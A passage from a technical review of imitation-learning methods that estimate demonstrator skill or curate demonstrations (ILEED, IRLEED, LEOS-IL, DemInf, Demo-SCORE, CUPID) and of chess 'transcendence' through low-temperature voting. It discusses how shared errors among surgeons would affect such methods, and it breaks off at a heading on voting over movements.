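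*Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) introduces ILEED, a method for learning from pooled demonstrations. It requires a record of who gave each demonstration but no ratings of their skill. It assumes that one good policy exists, and that each demonstrator follows it part of the time and acts at random otherwise.

The first step gives each demonstrator a skill that depends on the situation. A neural network turns the situation s into a list of numbers, f(s), which describes how much each of several abilities matters there. Demonstrator i has a matching list, ωᵢ, of how strong they are in each ability. Multiplying the lists item by item and adding up the results gives a single number, and the function σ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

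ρᵢ(s) = σ(f(s) · ωᵢ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Beliaev and colleagues give an example of a demonstrator whose strengths in two abilities are 50 and −1.79. The demonstrator's skill is almost exactly 1 where only the first ability matters and about 0.14 where only the second does.

The second step describes behaviour. If there are K possible actions and π is the good policy, demonstrator i chooses action a with probability

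Pᵢ(a | s) = ρᵢ(s) π(a | s) + (1 − ρᵢ(s)) / K.

The third step fits everything together by maximum likelihood, which means finding the policy and skills that make the recorded actions as probable as possible. With Dᵢ for demonstrator i's recordings, training maximises

Σᵢ Σ₍ₛ,ₐ₎∈Dᵢ log [ρᵢ(s) π(a | s) + (1 − ρᵢ(s)) / K].

If every skill is fixed at 1, ILEED becomes ordinary behavioural cloning with log loss. For continuous movements, ILEED replaces the random actions with a spread around the good policy's movement that widens as skill falls.

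Suppose there are four actions and the good policy always picks the same one. A demonstrator with skill 0.9 picks it with probability 0.9 + 0.1/4 = 0.925, and picks each of the others with probability 0.025. A demonstrator with skill 0.2 picks it with probability 0.2 + 0.8/4 = 0.4, and picks each of the others with probability 0.2.

Now suppose nobody knows which action is best, and the skilled demonstrator picks A while the other picks B. The probability of these choices is 0.925 × 0.2 = 0.185 if A is best and 0.025 × 0.4 = 0.01 if B is best, so the evidence favours A by 18.5 to 1. At least six demonstrators with skill 0.2 would all have to choose B to outweigh the one with skill 0.9.

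ILEED has to estimate those skills from the same recordings. Suppose the fitted policy always picks A, and a demonstrator picks A in a share m of recordings. The skill that fits best is then

ρ = (m − 1/4) / (1 − 1/4).

This is the formula for Cohen's kappa with chance agreement set at 25%. A demonstrator who matches the policy 92.5% of the time gets a skill of 0.9, and one who matches it 40% of the time gets 0.2. "Skill" in ILEED therefore means chance-corrected agreement with a policy learned from the demonstrators' own choices.

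The fit may also leave the group's overall skill uncertain. In the same example, skills of 0.9 and 0.2 with a perfect policy predict the same behaviour as skills of 1 and 0.22 with a policy that picks the best action 92.5% of the time. Beliaev and colleagues prove that the data can identify the right policy if the abilities each situation requires are known and overlap enough between situations. In practice, ILEED has to learn which abilities each situation requires as well.

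### What ILEED achieved

ILEED did best in simulated grid worlds, where the demonstrators' errors were random, as the method assumes. In one test, one of ten demonstrators followed a good policy 99% of the time and the other nine did so 1% of the time. On a task with moving obstacles, where the good policy earned a reward of 0.95, ILEED earned 0.91 and behavioural cloning 0.18. Although the nine poor demonstrators were the majority, they did not agree with one another, so no other policy could explain their choices.

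In another test, three demonstrators were each expert at one of three tasks and acted almost at random in the other two. ILEED combined their strengths and earned an average reward of 0.70, compared with 0.44 for the best single demonstrator. A version that assigned each person one fixed skill level earned 0.19. When all three demonstrators were good at all three tasks, ILEED earned 0.89, slightly less than the best demonstrator's 0.94.

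The results with human operators are less convincing. On robomimic's nut task, ILEED averaged 66.4% across seven combinations of operators, against 61.6% for BC-RNN. But with all six operators, the case most like a real pooled data set, both scored 78.0%. ILEED gained 7 to 8 points when the data came from two operators of the same grade, 3 to 4 points when they came from two grades, and nothing with all three. If the method worked by sorting good operators from bad, it should gain more when the grades are more mixed. The gains may instead come from another effect of the model that matters most when data are scarce, though each figure averages only three training runs.

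Chess provided better evidence that the estimated skills reflect actual skill. Beliaev and colleagues divided online players into five groups by rating and fitted ILEED to their endgames. The estimated skills rose with rating, from 0.9207 for the weakest group to 0.9329 for the strongest, although the top two groups differed by only 0.0001. Many chess positions have one clearly best move and many different bad ones, so strong players tend to agree with one another more than weak players do.

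### When most demonstrators share a bad habit

Errors in surgery may not scatter in this way, because surgeons learn from one another. Suppose ten surgeons repeatedly face the same situation, with four possible actions. Two always choose A, which is right, and eight always choose B, a bad habit they learned from the same teacher. ILEED can fit these choices by treating B as the good policy and giving the eight a skill of 1 and the two a skill of 0. The probability of observing one such choice from each surgeon is then (1/4)², or 1 in 16. If A is the good policy and the skills are reversed, the probability is (1/4)⁸, or 1 in 65,536.

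ILEED would therefore rank the surgeons in reverse order of skill, and more recordings would make that result more certain. It would also do worse than ordinary behavioural cloning, because after fitting it would never choose A, while behavioural cloning would choose A a fifth of the time.

If each surgeon has the same skill in every situation, their choices in other situations could reveal the mistake. Suppose the eight choose so erratically elsewhere that the model estimates their skill at 0.2, and that of the two at 0.9. Each choice of A by one of the two then multiplies the odds in favour of A by 37, while each choice of B by one of the eight only doubles the odds in favour of B. Two choices of A (37² = 1,369) therefore outweigh eight choices of B (2⁸ = 256). But if the eight are as steady as the two, the model favours B. Letting skill vary by situation helped in the three-task test,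 but it also makes the model more likely to give the minority too little weight in the situation where they are right.

With continuous movements, one person who is consistently wrong can mislead the method. Suppose a trainee places every stitch 3 mm from the wound edge, give or take 0.1 mm, and a consultant averages the correct 5 mm but varies by 1 mm. If the model has one shared centre and a separate spread for each person, the data are about nine times as likely, per pair of stitches (one from each person), with the centre at 3 mm as at 5 mm, so the trainee would count as the expert.

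Agreement among demonstrators is good evidence of skill when their mistakes are independent, which is why majority voting can make a chess model play better than the players it copied. But whether mistakes are independent depends on how the demonstrators learned and what they can see, and ILEED assumes independence without testing it. Its simulations gave each demonstrator separate random errors, so they could not reveal the problem of shared mistakes.

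### An older model for clinicians who disagree

Statisticians faced a similar problem when clinicians disagreed about the same patients. Dawid and Skene's 1979 model, which Beliaev and colleagues cite as a forerunner of their work, treats each patient's true condition as unknown and gives each clinician a separate table of error rates. One clinician's table might show that they call 30% of severe cases mild but almost never call a mild case severe.

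The usual way to fit the model is expectation-maximisation. It can start with the majority diagnosis for each patient and count how often each clinician disagrees with it. It then uses those error rates to recalculate the probability of each condition for each patient, counts the errors again, and repeats until the estimates converge.

Suppose two conditions, "severe" and "mild", are equally common, and one clinician is right 90% of the time while two others are right 60% of the time. If the first clinician says "severe" and the others say "mild", the first clinician's answer gives odds of 9 to 1 for "severe", and each of the other answers divides those odds by 1.5. The final odds are 4 to 1 for "severe", although the majority said "mild".

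A table of errors can represent a personal bias that ILEED's single skill number cannot. For example, the table would give the lenient surgeon who cast most of the dissenting votes in the Endoscapes gallbladder videos a high rate of passing inadequate views and a low rate of failing good ones. ILEED would treat the same surgeon as somewhat random. The problem is also easier with clinicians in one respect, because several of them can judge the same patient, whereas two people demonstrating a task rarely reach exactly the same situation, and each person's early choices change what that person faces later.

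Dawid and Skene's model assumes that clinicians make their errors independently once the patient's true condition is fixed, so it will treat a mistake that most of them share as the truth. The votes alone also don't determine which label is correct, because three clinicians who are each right 80% of the time produce the same pattern of agreement as three who are each wrong 80% of the time, if the two conditions are equally common. Researchers resolve this ambiguity by assuming that most people are right more often than not.

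### Adding biased aims

Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, replaced ILEED's random errors with a richer account of how demonstrators go wrong. Their method, IRLEED, infers a reward function and gives each demonstrator two personal quantities. The first is a bias εᵢ, which is the difference between what the demonstrator pursues and the true reward r. The second is a precision βᵢ, which is how reliably they choose what they prefer. For a single decision, the model is

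Pᵢ(a) ∝ exp[βᵢ (r(a) + εᵢ(a))].

For longer tasks, IRLEED replaces the immediate reward with one that includes the expected later consequences of an action.

Suppose a careful route is worth 1 and a quick route is worth 0. An unbiased demonstrator with a precision of 2 takes the careful route 88% of the time. A demonstrator with the same precision who overrates the quick route at 1.5 takes the careful one only 27% of the time, and if their precision rises to 10, less than 1% of the time. A model with only one skill number cannot represent how greater consistency makes a biased demonstrator worse.

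Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning does not separate these causes. Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that, under their model, fitting one reward function to pooled data from demonstrators who contribute equally gives a policy that earns exactly the demonstrators' average reward. IRLEED can do better if it removes the biases correctly.

In a simulated grid world, IRLEED scored 30.3% higher on average than the ordinary method. In a moon-landing game with three imprecise and biased demonstrators, the version of IRLEED trained only on recordings scored 1.34 times as much as the best demonstrator, while ILEED scored 0.84 times as much. But that demonstrator scored only 171, so IRLEED's score was about 229, below the 277 scored by the best demonstrator in the unbiased and precise group.

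IRLEED also made some use of mismatched human data. On the video game Space Invaders, training on recordings from a good program gave a score of 768, while training on recordings of human players, captured at a different frame rate and with different colours, gave only 123. Training on both sets gave 910. In a simulated hopping task, IRLEED handled a mixture of good and bad demonstrations better than its closest competitor, but it did better still with the good ones alone.

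The experiments drew each demonstrator's bias separately, so the biases tended to cancel. A bias that most demonstrators share would be much harder to remove, because the recordings reflect only the sum of the true reward and each person's bias. IRLEED separates the two by penalizing large biases. Suppose eight of ten surgeons overvalue speed by 1, the other two value it correctly, and all ten count equally. A squared penalty is then smallest when the estimated true reward overvalues speed by 0.8, which makes the two correct surgeons appear to undervalue it.

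The recordings also cannot show whether a difference in aims is a mistake. If one surgeon cuts a wide margin around a tumour and another spares tissue, IRLEED would model both as departing from a common aim that neither of them has.

### Practice, and a question for an expert

The successor, *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026), allows for consistent bad behaviour. Its method, LEOS-IL, assumes that every demonstrator mixes the same two policies, one good and one bad, in different proportions. It then trains a classifier to predict which demonstrator produced a recorded action.

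Suppose demonstrator X acts well 80% of the time, Y acts well 20% of the time, and both supply the same number of recordings. A good action then has an 80% chance of having come from X, and a bad action has a 20% chance. The classifier's guesses about who performed each action therefore separate good actions from bad ones, even if most of the data are bad. LEOS-IL alternates between scoring the actions and re-estimating what proportion of each demonstrator's actions are good.

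But the recordings don't show which pile is the good one. Calling the first pile bad swaps the two estimates, so that X acts well 20% of the time and Y 80%, and this explains the data equally well. Pan and colleagues settle the question by asking an expert to check a few actions. They used five in the main experiments and found that one worked about as well. This is the clearest demonstration in this line of work that patterns of agreement can separate two ways of acting, but that identifying the better one requires outside knowledge.

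In the second stage, the robot practises by reinforcement learning. LEOS-IL gives each action a reward of −log(1 − f), where f is the estimated probability that the action is good. The reward is 0.7 for f = 0.5 and 4.6 for f = 0.99. As the robot improves, the method also retrains the scorer on the robot's own behaviour, so the scores remain useful in situations the demonstrators never reached.

Pan and colleagues tested this with six simulated demonstrators on four simulated bodies that learn to move. Between 10% and 90% of each demonstrator's actions were good in the mixed group, compared with 5% to 15% in the poor group. The table shows average rewards. "Good data only" refers to a standard imitation method that learns from just the good actions and also through practice.

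| Body | Mixed: ILEED | Mixed: LEOS-IL | Mixed: good data only | Poor: ILEED | Poor: LEOS-IL | Poor: good data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,428 | 6,085 | 5,660 | 1,377 | 5,932 | 5,542 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,526 | 8,751 | 9,278 | 3,768 | 7,335 | 9,194 |
| Swimmer | 17 | 305 | 294 | 34 | 195 | 244 |
| Walker2d | 440 | 3,959 | 3,703 | 605 | 2,962 | 3,533 |

The comparison with ILEED is uneven, because ILEED gets no practice and assumes random errors, which these demonstrators did not make. But practice alone does not explain the gap, because the same standard method with practice, trained on all the data, earned only 1,387 on the mixed Ant data. Practice also helped to correct the labels. In the poor group, only 43 to 79% of the actions that LEOS-IL first labelled good were actually good. After practice, at least 88% were.

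Plain behavioural cloning scored higher on all four simulated robots when about 90% of the data were bad than when half were. On HalfCheetah, it scored 3,754 with about 90% bad data and 2,318 with half. This was the only difference clearly larger than the variation between runs, but it suggests that conflict between two ways of moving can harm a learner more than consistently poor demonstrations do.

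LEOS-IL was tested under easier conditions than a surgical team would face. The simulated demonstrators mixed exactly two policies, as the method assumes, and no humans took part. During practice, the method keeps a fixed share of the recorded actions as good examples, and the researchers set this to the true share, 50% for the mixed group and 10% for the poor one. The method also depends on differences between demonstrators. If every surgeon has the same bad habit equally often, the classifier learns nothing from it, and an expert's answer cannot help because there are no separate groups to tell apart.

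The full text of *Imitating the Imperfect* proves recovery of the optimal policy only under certain conditions, a narrower guarantee than its ICML 2026 conference abstract suggested. One condition rules out policies that score highly by repeating a few well-rated actions. The same problem arises when a robot improves its smoothness score with an unnecessary flick.

### Choosing demonstrations by what the robot does with them

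Another remedy is to select the recordings instead of estimating people's skill. Researchers call this data curation. Its simplest version looks only at the recordings. Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, score how predictable a demonstrator's actions are, given the situation. Their method, DemInf, estimates the mutual information

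I(S; A) = H(A) − H(A | S),

where H(A) measures how varied the actions are overall and H(A | S) how varied they remain once the situation is known. Suppose four situations are equally common and each calls for a different action. A demonstrator who always takes the matching action scores 2 bits. One who wavers evenly between two actions in every situation, while using all four equally often overall, scores 1 bit. One who does the same thing everywhere scores 0.

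Compared with training on all the data, DemInf improved success on robomimic's can task by over 10%, and it was the only method in the comparison that improved success on the nut task. But it has a weakness similar to ILEED's. A demonstrator who takes a different wrong action in each of the four situations, and repeats that action every time, also scores 2 bits.

Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025), in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, let the robot's own failures decide. Their method, Demo-SCORE, has four steps:

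1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations.
2. Let the robot attempt the task at several stages of training, and record whether each attempt succeeds.
3. Train a classifier to tell situations in successful attempts from those in failed ones, and check it on attempts from a different stage of training.
4. Use the classifier to score the original demonstrations, drop those that resemble failures, and train again.

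On a simulated peg task, average success rose from 79.9% to 94.4%, and it reached 92.0% with only ten attempts per stage. On four real tasks, the average gain was almost 30 percentage points. In a longer task, filling a cup with jellybeans, the retrained robot completed the whole sequence 20% of the time, while the original never did.

All the original demonstrations had succeeded, so filtering them by outcome would have removed none. Demo-SCORE tended to drop recordings in which a person reached for a strawberry from above or picked up a pen by the edge of its cap. People can make these techniques work, but the robot often could not, so the quality of a demonstration depends partly on the learner.

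*CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) estimates the effect of each demonstration more directly. After some trial runs, it calculates how strongly each demonstration pushed the policy towards the actions the policy took. That influence counts as positive if the run succeeded and negative if it failed, and the demonstration's score is the average over the runs. For example, a demonstration with an influence of 0.3 on the actions in one successful run and 0.8 on those in one failed run scores (0.3 − 0.8)/2 = −0.25, so removing it should help. The calculation uses an approximation called an influence function, which avoids retraining the policy without each demonstration in turn.

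In one CUPID test, a robot had to tuck a bin under a shelf-like receptacle. Two-thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin into place, and one-third picked it up and repositioned it first. The team then changed the weight distribution inside the bin, which the robot could not see, and sliding became unreliable. The original policy always slid the bin and failed every time. When trained on data selected by CUPID, the robot succeeded in 84 to 88% of attempts. DemInf scored the less common strategy as lower quality because it was more variable, and the robot trained on its selection kept sliding the bin.

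Each test had 25 attempts, so an 84% success rate is compatible with a true rate of about 64% to 95%, which is still clearly different from complete failure. A method that equates agreement with skill would have favoured sliding, and only the robot's failures showed that sliding no longer worked.

CUPID also raises doubts about human grades. On robomimic, DemInf selected demonstrations with higher average grades, yet policies trained on CUPID's selections did as well or better. A variant that combined CUPID with a measure of consistency beat selection by the human grades themselves in three of five comparisons. So even a surgical rating that predicts patients' outcomes well may not be the best way to choose recordings for training.

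Discarding data can also hurt performance. Agia and colleagues found that removing almost any demonstration from the nut task made a diffusion policy worse, while about 15% of the data was enough for lifting a cube. Hejna and colleagues got better results by filtering the nut data, but they used a simpler form of behavioural cloning. This fits Mandlekar and colleagues' finding that worse demonstrations harmed the plain learner and helped the one with memory. A more capable learner can often learn something useful from a poor demonstration, so whether to filter depends on the learner as well as the data.

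The methods differ in what they need besides the recordings:

| Method | Demonstrators' identities | Robot attempts | Outside information about what is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILEED | Yes | No | None |
| IRLEED | Yes | Optional | None |
| LEOS-IL | Yes | Yes, for practice | One to five answers from an expert |
| DemInf | No | No | None |
| Demo-SCORE | No | Yes, about 100 | Success or failure of each attempt |
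| CUPID | No | Yes, 25 to 100 | Success or failure of each attempt |

A surgical robot would have to make its attempts on models or tissue removed from the body, and the results would depend heavily on how the team defines success. If a stitch counts as successful when the needle comes out on the other side, Demo-SCORE and CUPID will keep any habit that achieves this, including one that makes the wound leak a week later.

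A small number of attempts can also miss rare failures. If a bad technique causes damage in 5% of attempts, there is a 28% chance that 25 attempts will include no failures. Without failures, Demo-SCORE could not train its classifier, and CUPID would count every success in the technique's favor. The team would need hundreds of attempts, or a measurement that varies each time, such as the pressure a join withstands before it leaks.

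## A chess model that outplayed the people it learned from

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a chess model on games by people rated no higher than 1000, and it played at a rating of roughly 1450 to 1500. The model had no reward function and no estimate of anyone's skill, and it did not practise. This result goes against the usual view in the field, which is that an imitation learner can be expected to equal its demonstrators at best, because training makes it resemble them. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes the learner as "not in general intended to outperform the expert".

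They call this transcendence. A model transcends its experts if its average reward on a set of test situations is higher than that of the best expert who contributed data, not just higher than that of the average expert.

### Why a perfect copy earns only the average

Zhang and colleagues first prove that copying alone cannot achieve this. They assume that the learner has unlimited data and that, in every situation, each of k experts is equally likely to have supplied the recorded action. Log loss is then lowest when the learner's probabilities match the experts' average:

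f̄(y | x) = (1/k) Σᵢ fᵢ(y | x),

where fᵢ(y | x) is the probability that expert i takes action y in situation x. Expected reward is each action's reward weighted by its probability, so averaging the probabilities also averages the rewards:

R(f̄) = (1/k) Σᵢ R(fᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ R(fᵢ).

If three experts choose the best move 70%, 60% and 50% of the time, a perfect copy chooses it 60% of the time.

The proof treats each situation separately, but in a task with several steps the result depends on whether the learner has a memory of earlier steps. Suppose a task has two steps and succeeds only if both are right. One expert always gets the first step right and the second wrong, and the other does the reverse, so neither ever succeeds. A copy with no memory of the first step gets each step right half the time, so it succeeds in a quarter of its attempts. A copy with memory imitates the same expert at both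 steps, so it always makes that expert's mistake and never succeeds. The chess models take the whole game so far as input, so they are closer to the copy with memory.

### Turning the copy into a vote

The way out is to change how the model chooses its actions after training. A trained model gives each possible action a probability, and ordinary sampling picks each action that often. Low-temperature sampling picks the most probable actions more often than that. With temperature τ, the usual formula is

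p_τ(y) = p(y)^(1/τ) / Σ p(y′)^(1/τ),

where the sum runs over all the possible actions y′. (The paper's proofs use a slightly different formula with the same limit.) Suppose the model gives the best move a probability of 60% and four wrong moves 10% each. At τ = 1 nothing changes. At τ = 0.5 the formula squares the probabilities, and the best move's share rises to 0.36/(0.36 + 4 × 0.01), or 90%. At τ = 0.1 it is practically 100%.

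So at a very low temperature the model always takes the most common action in its training data. Zhang and Malach (2024), in a blog post also titled *Transcendence*, compare this to a beginner who plays whatever move an auditorium of 1000-rated players shouts loudest. Most of those players will blunder at some point in the game, but rarely at the same moment.

The paper calls this a majority vote, although the winning action only needs more votes than any other, not more than half. The votes are recorded actions, not each expert's first choice, so the winner can be an action that no expert prefers. Suppose one expert goes left 55% of the time and takes the middle route 45%, while another goes right 55% of the time and takes the middle route 45%. The middle route wins with 45% of the pooled votes, against 27.5% for each side.

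Zhang and colleagues prove that a model sampled at a sufficiently low temperature beats the best expert if and only if always taking the most common action does. It is harder to say when the most common action is a good one, but they give two sufficient conditions.

One case is a single expert who makes random errors. Suppose there are 30 legal moves, and the expert picks one at random 90% of the time and plays the best move otherwise. The best move then turns up 13% of the time and each of the others 3% of the time, so the vote is always right. The vote can turn an expert who is right about one time in eight into a perfect player, but this depends heavily on the errors being random.

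The other is a group of experts who are good at different things. Suppose five specialists each know the best move in a different fifth of all positions and choose at random among 30 moves elsewhere. Each plays the best move about 23% of the time. In any position, the specialist who knows the best move gives it a fifth of the votes. The other four split theirs evenly among the 30 moves, so each wrong move gets under 3% and the best move always wins. But if two of those four choose the same wrong move, it gets about 41% of the votes and the best move gets 21%.

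Shared errors have just as extreme an effect in simpler cases. If every expert picks the best move 60% of the time and errs independently, the majority vote is always right, provided there are enough recordings. With only one wrong alternative, a majority of three votes is right 64.8% of the time, and a majority of 101 votes about 98%. But if two of three experts make the same mistake and the third is right, an ordinary copy would be right a third of the time, while a low-temperature copy would always be wrong.

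A model can also meet the definition of transcendence and still be wrong every time in some situations. Suppose errors scatter as above in 90% of situations, while in the other 10% two of the three experts share a mistake. The best expert is right 64% of the time overall. The model, which follows the majority vote, is right 90% of the time, but it always makes the shared mistake in the remaining 10%. A surgical robot trained this way could be unsafe despite its high average if those were the situations in which patients come to harm.

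### Blindfold chess against Stockfish

The chess models, called ChessFormer, have 50 million parameters each, which is small for a language model. Zhang and colleagues trained them on games played on Lichess, a free online chess server, between January and October 2023. From about a billion games, the team kept only those by players rated below a cutoff of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The average player is rated around 1500. The models learned to predict the next character in a written record of the moves. They were not given the board position, the rules or the players' ratings.

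Each model then played 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a chess engine. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries. The team had estimated the levels' Lichess ratings at about 1552, 1842 and 2142 by playing them against Maia, a family of programs that imitate human players.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500. They exceeded their caps only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap at any temperature.

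A lead of 450 points is large. By the standard Elo formula, a player rated 1000 would score about 4 points in 100 games against the weakest Stockfish level, while a player rated 1450 would score about 36. The two stronger levels add little information, because the 1450-rated player would score only about 11 points in 200 games against them. The ratings therefore depend mainly on 100 games against one engine, and engines set to play badly do not make the same mistakes as people. These limitations could shift the ratings somewhat, but they are unlikely to explain a 450-point lead.

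To find where the gain came from, the team examined 100 games that the model capped at 1000 had played at the lowest temperature. In each position, they used Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning to compare the model's move with 100 moves drawn at ordinary temperature. Low temperature improved that chance by 2.15 percentage points on average. The improvement was small in most positions but much larger in a few, sometimes above 5 points. This fits the idea that weak players do reasonably well until they blunder, and that the vote removes many of the blunders.

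The model was still not a good player. Its moves matched Stockfish's first choice 29.6% of the time at the lowest temperature and 22.6% at ordinary temperature. If the conditions in the proofs held exactly and the model had learned the players' habits perfectly, the low-temperature figure would be close to 100%.

Because the model writes moves one character at a time, it also may not choose the move that would win the vote described in the proofs. Suppose 40% of players open with the pawn move e4, 30% with the knight move Nf3 and 30% with the knight move Nc3. The pawn move is the most common, but "N" is the most common first character, so a model at very low temperature would move a knight.

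Two smaller tests gave similar results. In a simulation, five experts labeled data using imperfect versions of the same rule. A model trained on their labels beat the best expert when the experts differed a lot and the temperature was low. Lower temperatures also improved several language models' answers to reading-comprehension questions, but that test did not compare the models with the people whose writing they were trained on.

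The effect was known before 2024. Zhang and Malach name Maia as their main inspiration, because a version trained on players rated 1100 to 1200 consistently plays at about 1500. Maia's developers, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, had already given much the same explanation in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*. They compare playing Maia to playing a committee of 1100-rated players whose individual mistakes tend to average out. The 2024 paper adds the proof that copying alone is not enough, and a direct test of temperature.

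### Why the third model stopped at 1500

Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to a lack of diversity in its data. They suggest that a 1000-rated player is like a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player is not like a 2000-rated player who makes random errors. To check, they measured how varied people's moves were in common positions, using normalised entropy:

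−Σ p(y) log₂ p(y) / log₂ n,

where n is the number of legal moves. The result is 0 if everybody plays the same move and 1 if every move is equally common. Average entropy fell as the rating cap rose, as their explanation predicts.

This evidence is weak, partly because it compares only three models. The measure also covers only positions with more than 100 recorded moves, which are mostly openings and endgames. Most positions after about move 16 occur only once in the data, and many of the blunders that decide games probably happen there. Entropy also rises by the same amount whether players split evenly between two good openings or between a good move and a blunder, but the vote can remove an error only in the second case.

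The Maia results seem to conflict with a general limit at 1500. Anderson and colleagues trained nine versions of Maia, for ratings from 1100 to 1900, and report that each plays above the level it was trained on, though their announcement gives no figures for this. If they are right, the limit may have more to do with ChessFormer, which has to work out the position from the written moves.

Model size alone probably isn't the explanation. In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) started with the three ChessFormer models and a fourth of the same size trained without a rating cap, then trained each further on grandmasters' games. Results improved slightly as the cap rose from 1000 to 1500, then jumped with the uncapped model. The researchers attribute the jump to more diverse training data, but those data also included stronger players, so the comparison can't separate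 the effects of diversity and quality.

I would expect mistakes that players share to matter too.

The vote removes scattered errors but not the errors that most players make together. Anderson and colleagues show a position with a tempting but wrong pawn move that, according to their models, players stop choosing only at a rating of about 1500. When someone makes a terrible blunder, Maia predicts that exact move more than a quarter of the time, so blunders in chess are partly predictable.

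A newer model trained on stronger players has not repeated the large gain. In *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) trained a model with 210 million parameters on about a billion Lichess games between players rated 1800 or higher. The model always plays the legal move it rates most probable, in effect taking a vote among the players it copied. It reached a rating of 1837 against Stockfish, and a version trained further on players rated at least 2200 reached 1890. Badanin warns that these ratings are on the engine's scale, not Lichess's, so they don't prove that the model is weaker than the people it copied. They also give no sign that it is stronger.

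### Denoising, selection and generalisation

Voting is only one way for a model to exceed its sources. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, distinguish three:

- *Skill denoising* removes independent errors by voting, as in the chess experiment.
- *Skill selection* takes each answer from the people who know that subject.
- *Skill generalisation* combines what different people know to answer something that none of them could.

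To test them, the team built a large network of facts about invented people and places, so that the facts could not already be in any language model's training data. Each simulated expert knew some of the facts, believed false versions of others, and wrote short paragraphs about them. The team trained language models on these paragraphs and then had them complete facts.

When each of 100 experts knew only 20% of the facts and made errors independently, denoising raised accuracy to more than 80% for a model that always gave its most probable answer. At a temperature of 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to the experts' own.

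Selection does not need a low temperature, because it does not assume that every expert is equally likely to have supplied each recording. Suppose two surgeons have opposite strengths. Each does well in 90% of one kind of case and 50% of the other, and the two kinds are equally common, so each does well in 70% of cases overall. If each supplies 80% of the recordings for the kind they are good at, an ordinary copy does well in 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82% of cases. If each supplies half the recordings of each kind, the copy does well in 70%. Abreu and colleagues prove that, with two experts, an ordinary copy can beat both only if the expert who is better in a situation also tends to supply more of the data for it.

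In their experiment, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts but wrote more often about subjects they knew. With enough experts, the models' accuracy was nearly perfect, and it improved as the experts kept more closely to their own subjects. Voting fails when non-experts share misconceptions, and the team presents selection as the remedy. However, the simulation appears to have generated each expert's false beliefs at random, so it is a weak test of a misconception shared by a whole profession.

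Generalisation was harder. For example, the model had to name the spouse of an invented country's president when one expert knew who the president was, another knew whom that president had married, and the model had never seen the two facts joined. It was right 34% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing the most common answer of the right type. Rephrasing the training paragraphs in different ways raised this to 37%. Accuracy rose to 62% when the model could write down the intermediate step, but Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns the problem into selection, since at least one expert knows each step.

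A learner can also outperform a single teacher for a while if it hasn't yet fully copied that teacher. In *Beyond the Teacher* (2026), language models attempted simulated household tasks while a teacher model's probabilities guided their choices. At their best point in training, the students solved 57.4% of the tasks that their teachers usually failed and at least 93% of the ones their teachers usually solved. Early training corrected the students' mistakes faster than it suppressed good actions to which the teacher gave a low probability. This doesn't contradict the proof about perfect copies, because a student that matched its teacher completely would earn the same reward as the teacher.

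### Experts from the same school

Surgeons who trained together are less likely than anonymous chess players to make independent errors. Some of their errors do vary, and a vote would help with those. For example, the surgeon who relabelled the phases of operations for the Heidelberg data set did not fully agree with the original labels. But a hospital's surgeons may all hold the needle at the same wrong angle because one consultant taught them to, and a vote would not correct that.

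Suppose there are two techniques, each school has a 60% chance of teaching the better one, and every surgeon does what their school taught. A majority vote among 300 surgeons, 100 from each of three schools, is right 64.8% of the time, the same as a vote among three surgeons who chose independently. With 300 surgeons split evenly among 15 schools, the vote would be right 79% of the time. If all 300 had chosen independently, it would be right more than 99.9% of the time. A team that wants to benefit from voting should therefore recruit demonstrators from more schools before recruiting more from the same school.

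Adding more experts will not help if they all learned from the same source. Frisoni and colleagues raise a similar concern about chess, where players who study the same engine recommendations may come to play alike. Their remedy was to train a separate model on each grandmaster's games, combine five of these models, and add a component that chooses two of the five at each stage of the calculation. Against the weakest Stockfish level, the combined model scored 15 points more out of 100 than the model they had started from, while the best single-player model scored 11.5 points more. The combined model also beat versions built from random divisions of the same games, so grouping the games by player helped. These results do not show that the model outplayed grandmasters, and the single-player models made an illegal move in roughly 13 to 22% of their games.

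Sriraman and colleagues state more exactly how scattered an expert's errors must be. Suppose an expert acts wrongly with probability η, and no single wrong action makes up more than a share ρ of the errors. When the learner does not know the pattern of errors in advance, their guarantee requires η(1 + ρ) to be below 1. In other words, the right action, with probability 1 − η, must be more common than the most common error, with probability at most ηρ. An expert who is wrong 60% of the time can still be a good source if no one mistake accounts for as many as two-thirds of the errors. The guarantee also requires that the learner can ask the expert about situations the learner itself has reached.

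Selection could let a correct minority prevail, but only if they supply most of the recordings of the situation in question. If two surgeons in ten use the correct technique and the other eight share a bad habit, each of the two must supply more than four times as many recordings as each of the eight. This might happen if patients with a rare problem all go to the two surgeons who treat it best, but it will not happen for a routine step that every surgeon performs equally often.

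Adding votes from the same source does little to correct errors those votes share. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, had three language models answer 150 competition mathematics questions 16 times each and took the most common answer. When that answer was wrong, the right one appeared among the 16 only 43% of the time. Eight further attempts by the same model rarely changed the result. Having the model write and run eight programs worked better. When the programs could replace the original answer only if at least six agreed, they corrected 2.6 errors per 100 cases and introduced none.

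These votes all came from one model, which is an extreme case of voters sharing the same training. Adding a second model helped the weaker ones, but no combination clearly beat the stronger of its two models alone. For surgery, this suggests that pooling a good surgeon's recordings with those of weaker surgeons may be no better than using the good surgeon's alone, and that an independent check, such as testing a surgical join for leaks, may be more useful than another hundred opinions.

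### Voting on movements

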